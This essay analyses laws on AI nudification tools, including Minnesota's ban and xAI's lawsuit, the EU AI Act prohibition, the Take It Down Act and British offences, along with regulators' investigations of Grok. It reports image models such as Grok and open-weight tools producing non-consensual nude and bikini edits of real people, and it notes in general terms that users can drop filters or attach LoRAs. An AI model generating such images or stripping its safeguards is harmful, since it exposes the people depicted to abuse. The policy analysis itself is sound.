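Identity and consent checks can allow lawful edits that safeguards would otherwise block, but they collect sensitive data, sometimes from people in the images who never chose to use the service. Adult performers need these checks more than most people, but many have good reason to keep their legal names separate from their work.

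Some users on Google's forum are willing to provide an identity document or a selfie in return for fewer restrictions. This would prove that they are adults, which is a sensible condition for making pornography about invented people. But a verified adult can still upload a photo of a colleague who hasn't agreed to the edit.

### The free-expression objection

The sharpest argument about expression concerns a Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026. The law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) objects that the law counts the inner thigh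 as an intimate part and covers people who edit their own photos or have the subject's consent.

xAI sued to overturn the law. Its complaint includes satirical pictures of Donald Trump in scant clothing, and argues that the law bans "humorous, scientific, artistic, satirical or innocuous images", as MPR News (2026) reports. Mike Masnick, who thinks society should shun people who use nudification apps, largely agrees with xAI in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). He contrasts the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because it was narrow and made exceptions for cases unlikely to cause harm.

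The objection about consent is stronger than the one about satire, because the law covers only pictures so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown. An absurd enough parody might not qualify, but someone editing her own photo has no such defence. The older law is still only a partial model for an editing tool. A court can ask the person in a shared picture whether she agreed, but the tool has to allow or refuse an edit before the picture exists.

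Liability without an exception for honest effort could also make companies far too cautious. xAI complains in its lawsuit that the law has no such exception, according to Fortune (2026). The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to access or use such a tool, Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*. At the $0.039 per image that Yang and colleagues paid to use Gemini, one maximum fine would equal the price of about 12.8 million edits. Actual fines might be much lower, but a company that took the maximum seriously would have a strong reason to refuse all edits involving swimwear.

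### How victims' advocates answer

Supporters of strict safeguards reply that the two kinds of error do very different amounts of harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes three women who testified to state legislators. A man they had known and trusted had made sexual images of all three and dozens of other women. One missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt. Another, who was six months pregnant, stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. The third was afraid to leave her house for weeks.

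A rough calculation supports the advocates. Suppose a wrongful block wastes 30 seconds of someone's time. With one check and 0.1% abuse, preventing each abusive edit would take about five minutes of other people's time. A second independent check would take only about an hour and three quarters for each extra abusive edit it caught. Not every abusive edit causes as much harm as these women described, and some blocked abusers will find another tool, but the harm prevented still far outweighs the time lost. Attorney General Keith Ellison also told Fortune that nudification "robs the target of their dignity", a harm that can't be converted into minutes of a shopper's time.

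Critics would rather punish the people who make or share abusive pictures than restrict the tools. Advocates answer that punishment often comes too late or never happens. RAINN, an American organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence, told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. Even a successful prosecution can't retrieve every copy of a picture.

The state also argues that its law regulates what a tool can do, not speech, and that xAI would lose only money. A federal judge refused to block the law in September, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms and interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. An appeals court then paused enforcement on 2 October while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports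 that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it does not show which side has the better argument.

Comparing victims' losses with xAI's leaves out the lawful users. The 30-second estimate is far too low for a swimwear designer whose work the editor refuses every day. Victims' interests still justify some of this burden on lawful users when an edit would expose a real person, because the operator can't tell from the photo whether she agreed. Because no real person is exposed, they don't justify refusing a text prompt for an invented adult in a nightdress, one of the lingerie seller's complaints.

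## What the law requires at each point

Laws against synthetic NCII have mostly punished the people who share it. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has also banned many of the tools that make it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

### How a company or a user can break the EU ban

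The AI Act distinguishes providers, which put an AI system on the market, from deployers, which use one. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An app advertised as a way to undress women in photos is an obvious example.

A provider can also break the ban with a general-purpose editor if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The word "reproducible" presumably protects a company whose editor once produced a nude picture that nobody can get again. But image models' outputs are partly random, so regulators will have to decide how often an abusive request must succeed before the outcome counts as reproducible. Reuters reporters succeeded in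 45 of 55 attempts with Grok, which would meet any sensible threshold, though many of those pictures may not have been explicit enough for the ban to apply.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making forbidden images. A furniture shop whose editor has poor safeguards does not break it, and neither does someone who gets a nude result by accident.

It is doubtful that the ban covers private individuals acting for personal reasons, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a "personal non-professional activity", and the new regulation didn't change that definition. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate for his own amusement seems to fall outside the ban, while someone who sells such images on a forum is probably covered. Alexandersson disagrees and reads the ban as covering private individuals too.

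So only national criminal law applies to the teenager. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such pictures, but not making them and keeping them private. Germany plans to criminalise creating them as well, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Regeln für KI-Entwickler*.

A parallel ban covers systems that make CSAM. It has no exception for consent, and the child doesn't have to be a real, identifiable person.

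### Which pictures count

The ban on images of adults covers sexually explicit activity and intimate parts, which the regulation lists as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

A picture is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way. The setting can be absurd, and the body doesn't have to match the person's real one. A nudified picture can therefore be illegal even though the naked body in it is invented, contrary to what some users of nudification tools argue. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

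The regulation doesn't define "identifiable". EU data protection law, the most likely model for a definition, counts people as identifiable if others can identify them indirectly. On that reading, a recognisable tattoo or bedroom could make someone identifiable even if the editor had distorted their face.

If the uploaded picture already shows intimate parts, an edit counts only if it exposes more of them or changes the nature of a sexual act. The table applies these rules to examples in which the person pictured is an adult and, unless stated otherwise, hasn't agreed.

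| Edit | Covered by the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clothed colleague made nude | Yes | Exposes intimate parts |
| A topless photo made fully nude | Yes | Increases exposure |
| A clothed colleague put in a bikini | No | Shows no intimate parts |
| A stolen nude made brighter | No | Exposes nothing more |
| A stolen nude moved to the victim's office | No | Changes only the background |
| A nude picture of an invented adult | No | Shows no identifiable person |
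| A patient's photo used to simulate surgery, with explicit consent | No | The patient agreed |

Bikini pictures are the regulation's biggest gap. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the Grok pictures that created the pressure for a ban would still be legal under it. Sheer fabric is harder to classify, because the person is dressed but the picture may show every intimate part the regulation lists.

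There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. It protects virtual try-on, which the regulation explicitly permits if the picture exposes no intimate parts or the person has consented. It also gives software a clearer test than whether a picture is "sexualised", which even trained researchers disagree about. But the ban doesn't help the woman in the bikini picture or the woman whose stolen nude now seems to show her at work. Both have to rely on other laws about privacy, harassment or the use of their image.

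Doctors get a further exception for patients who can't consent, such as in an emergency. For CSAM, the regulation allows police work and safety testing, but only where national law already gives the people doing it a defence. So a developer that wants to test whether its editor can produce CSAM still has to check its own country's criminal law.

### The safeguards that the regulation lists

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, gives examples of suitable safeguards for every point where an edit can be stopped.

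| Place | Measures in recital 12 | If someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Safe prompt design, prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering | The user can leave them out |
| Weights | Data cleaning, refusal training | They last until someone retrains the model |
| Output | Output controls, content classification and filtering | The user can leave them out |
| Accounts and distribution | Usage restrictions, abuse detection, a way to report abuse and get it acted on | The developer can set licence terms and ask hosts to remove copies |

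The recital says safeguards "could include" these measures, so a provider doesn't need all of them. It also suggests that companies could track and report misuse if they keep control of their systems, for instance by offering them through a website.

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden images. The binding article is stricter, because it requires measures that "reliably prevent" them. Neither sets a numerical threshold. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, 0.52% of the prompts designed to get forbidden sexual images succeeded. At that rate, 100,000 such requests would produce about 520 unsafe images. A regulator could judge that to be reliable prevention or a failure to prevent abuse.

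Tying the standard to the state of the art makes it harder for a company to claim that something is impossible when its competitors do it, as Grok's competitors did in Reuters' tests. The standard should also rise over time, so an editor that complies in 2026 could fall short a few years later even if it hasn't gotten worse.

The word "demonstrably" may turn out to matter most, because a provider that has never measured how often its editor undresses people will find it hard to demonstrate compliance. Since the law's test is whether an edit increased exposure, operators now have a legal reason to compare each result with the uploaded photo.

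Under Recital 12, tools made specifically for nude pictures of real people should also have safeguards that allow "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person depicted. A box that the user ticks collects nothing from that person, so it is unlikely to be enough.

The regulation also says the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to make images. An editor may therefore be allowed to draw nude bodies if its safeguards prevent abuse. Unlike Minnesota's law, the EU ban allows for consent and for a company's honest efforts. This makes the ban easier to defend against free-expression objections, but it also makes it easier for companies to argue that weak safeguards were reasonable.

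### When the weights are public

The ban applies to AI systems. According to the AI Act's recitals, a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only a model's weights could therefore argue that it hasn't put a system on the market.

There are good arguments against letting developers rely on this. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from its ban on prohibited practices. Recital 12 also says that corrective measures should take account of how a provider distributes its system, "such as open-source releases", which suggests lawmakers thought the ban could reach such releases. Developers also often publish weights with code to run them or a demonstration page, and that package looks much more like a system than the weights alone. Alexandersson concludes that it isn't clear whether the ban covers distributing only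 the weights.

The law is clearer about people further down the chain. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that if someone removes the safeguards from an open model, the law treats the result as a new system and holds that person responsible for it. A business that uses a downloaded model to offer a website for undressing people in uploaded photos is plainly a provider. Alexandersson would also treat someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people as a provider. That fits the purpose of the ban, but a LoRA is even less of a complete system than the model it attaches to, so its maker could raise the same objection as the model's developer.

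If an open release counts as a system, its developer's responsibility depends on what users can do "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, so the readings below are guesses from its wording.

| What the user does | Is it a significant modification? |
|---|---|
| Rewords a refused request or tries it again | No |
| Runs the model without its separate safety filter | Probably not |
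| Attaches a LoRA that someone else made | Unclear |
| Retrains the model on nude pictures | Probably |

The LoRA row matters most. Attaching a LoRA seems like a significant change because it alters how the model behaves, but the user only has to download a small file. If courts look at the change to the model, a developer isn't responsible for what other people's LoRAs add. If they look at the user's effort, the ban could cover almost any open-weight image model, because add-ons for sexual content appear soon after a popular model is released.

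How much effort a misuse takes is the better test of whether the danger was foreseeable, but if applied strictly, it would make developers answer for files they didn't write and can't delete. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, has warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies, Köver reports. A fair middle position would hold developers responsible for what their model does as released and after easy, predictable changes that they could have tested for, but not for what it does after others have extensively retrained it.

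Some cases don't depend on whether a modification is significant, because a plain prompt is enough and no technical modification has taken place. A European watchdog found that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than those nine.

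The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day the ban took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version will probably influence regulators, but it is unlikely to settle the status of bare weights. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which the new ones will complement, as non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

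### Who enforces the ban, and the size of the fines

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. Grok on X fits both descriptions. A national authority handles a small nudification website that runs someone else's open-weight model.

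Authorities that may not be ready must therefore handle the hardest targets. Germany has given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for all its AI Act duties. Austria hadn't named an authority when the ban began, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the country's Green party. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

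The headline fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure is the limit for large companies, but the lower one is the limit for small and medium-sized enterprises. This makes an enormous difference:

$$\text{turnover of €10 billion: } \max(€35\text{m},\ 0.07 \times €10\text{bn}) = €700\text{ million}$$

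$$\text{turnover of €5 million: } \min(€35\text{m},\ 0.07 \times €5\text{m}) = €350{,}000$$

The reduced limit makes sense for a start-up that misjudged its filters, but much less for a small business whose purpose is nudification, because such a business could treat a fine of 7% of a year's income as a running cost. An order to withdraw the product threatens it more than the fine does, provided that someone can enforce the order against an operator outside the EU.

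### The first morning of the ban

Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in both Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

The two researchers tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None of the sites rejected it because of its content. Eight started undressing the woman without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-ups asking users to confirm that they had consent. Shultz said the ban was "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier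 App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

One morning is too short to judge enforcement, but the deadline alone didn't make most of these operators leave, even though they had known about it for months.

The test also has a legal weakness, because the woman in the picture doesn't exist and the ban protects only identifiable people. A site could claim that it would have refused a real person's photo. Nothing in the results supports that claim, but a regulator would need to disprove it. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real photos that people have donated. Donated photos are more practical, since a regulator could use them without an offshore operator's cooperation.

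At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The label is only the sites' own, but it is some of the most direct evidence so far of which models they use. Each site is the provider of its nudification system however the question about bare weights is resolved, but Alibaba's responsibility depends on the answer.

Only about a sixth of the sites' visits came from the EU, so an operator could comply with the ban by blocking EU visitors and still keep most of its business.

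### The duty to mark AI images

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which took full effect on the same day, requires providers to mark AI-generated or altered images in a form that software can detect. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, which allows for the fact that no watermark survives everything. Standard editing aids are exempt, as are edits that don't substantially alter the picture. Brightening a photo is clearly exempt and turning a red coat green might be, but replacing a clothed body with a nude one isn't.

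The AI Act separately requires users ("deployers") to tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

Article 50(2) applies to the output, which it requires to be marked as AI-generated. The mark could help a victim find out which company's tool made a picture, but it won't do much about nudification sites, which already ignore a ban with larger fines. Marking a forbidden picture also doesn't make it lawful. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm or "being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

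### The United States: removal within 48 hours

The main American federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, applies almost entirely to distribution. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher caused or intended harm.

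Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part. EU law sets no fixed deadline, which Shultz and colleagues criticize in their audit of the European Parliament.

The 48-hour deadline helps someone whose picture is spreading and gives platforms much less excuse for delay, but the victim has to find the picture and report it first. Platforms' duty to look for identical copies doesn't cover new versions of a nudified picture. Each new version needs its own report, which starts another 48 hours.

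The Act doesn't punish someone who makes a nudified picture of an adult without sharing it, and it doesn't ban the tools. States have tried to fill that gap, most ambitiously in Minnesota. The EU bans the tools but, unlike the Act, sets no deadline for removing images. The US and the EU could each usefully adopt the other's rule.

### Britain: the person who asks

British law goes further against individual users. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one or ask someone else to. Asking can be an offence even if nobody replies. This offence is well suited to forums like the 4chan board, where most people relied on others to run the software.

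The British definition of an intimate picture is also wider than the EU's. It includes pictures of people shown only in underwear or in transparent clothing, so it covers some of the Grok pictures that the EU ban leaves out. Older laws cover sexual images of children.

In December 2025 the government said it would also criminalise creating and supplying nudification tools. This would bring Britain closer to the EU's approach, though Britain would rely on criminal prosecution rather than regulatory fines.

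Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees platforms under the Online Safety Act. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted British rules also require platforms to remove synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) within 48 hours.

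| Law | Where it mainly acts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on tools | The provider's input checks, weights and output checks | Bikini pictures, and probably people acting privately |
| EU marking duty | Output | Whether the picture should exist at all |
| US Take It Down Act | Distribution | Making pictures of adults and keeping them private, and supplying tools |
| British creation and request offences | The user, before or during the edit | Companies whose tools users misuse |
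| UK Online Safety Act | Distribution | Some tools that only show results to the user |
| Minnesota's law, currently paused | The tool and its operator | People who share pictures made elsewhere |

### Investigations of X and Grok

Three European regulators opened investigations within two months of the flood of Grok pictures. All three used laws that predate the ban on nudification tools, and each investigation concerns a different part of the process.

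Ofcom's investigation of X, announced on 12 January 2026, covers distribution, including whether X assessed the risk to British users and removed illegal pictures quickly enough. Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. This gap in the law means X could face a penalty for a picture that Grok posted publicly, but Ofcom can't investigate the creation of the same picture privately in the app.

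The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They concern whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it launched Grok's features in the EU. This is closer to a test of whether the safeguards were good enough, but the Commission can still examine Grok only as part of a platform under this law. It can use the AI Act to examine the image system directly for anything Grok has done since 2 December.

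Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X's handling of personal data for the whole EU, opened its inquiry on 17 February. The commission is treating the photos of real people that Grok edited as personal data and examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing them. Data protection law could cover some edits that the ban does not, because it applies to a photo of an identifiable person whether the edit shows them nude or in a bikini.
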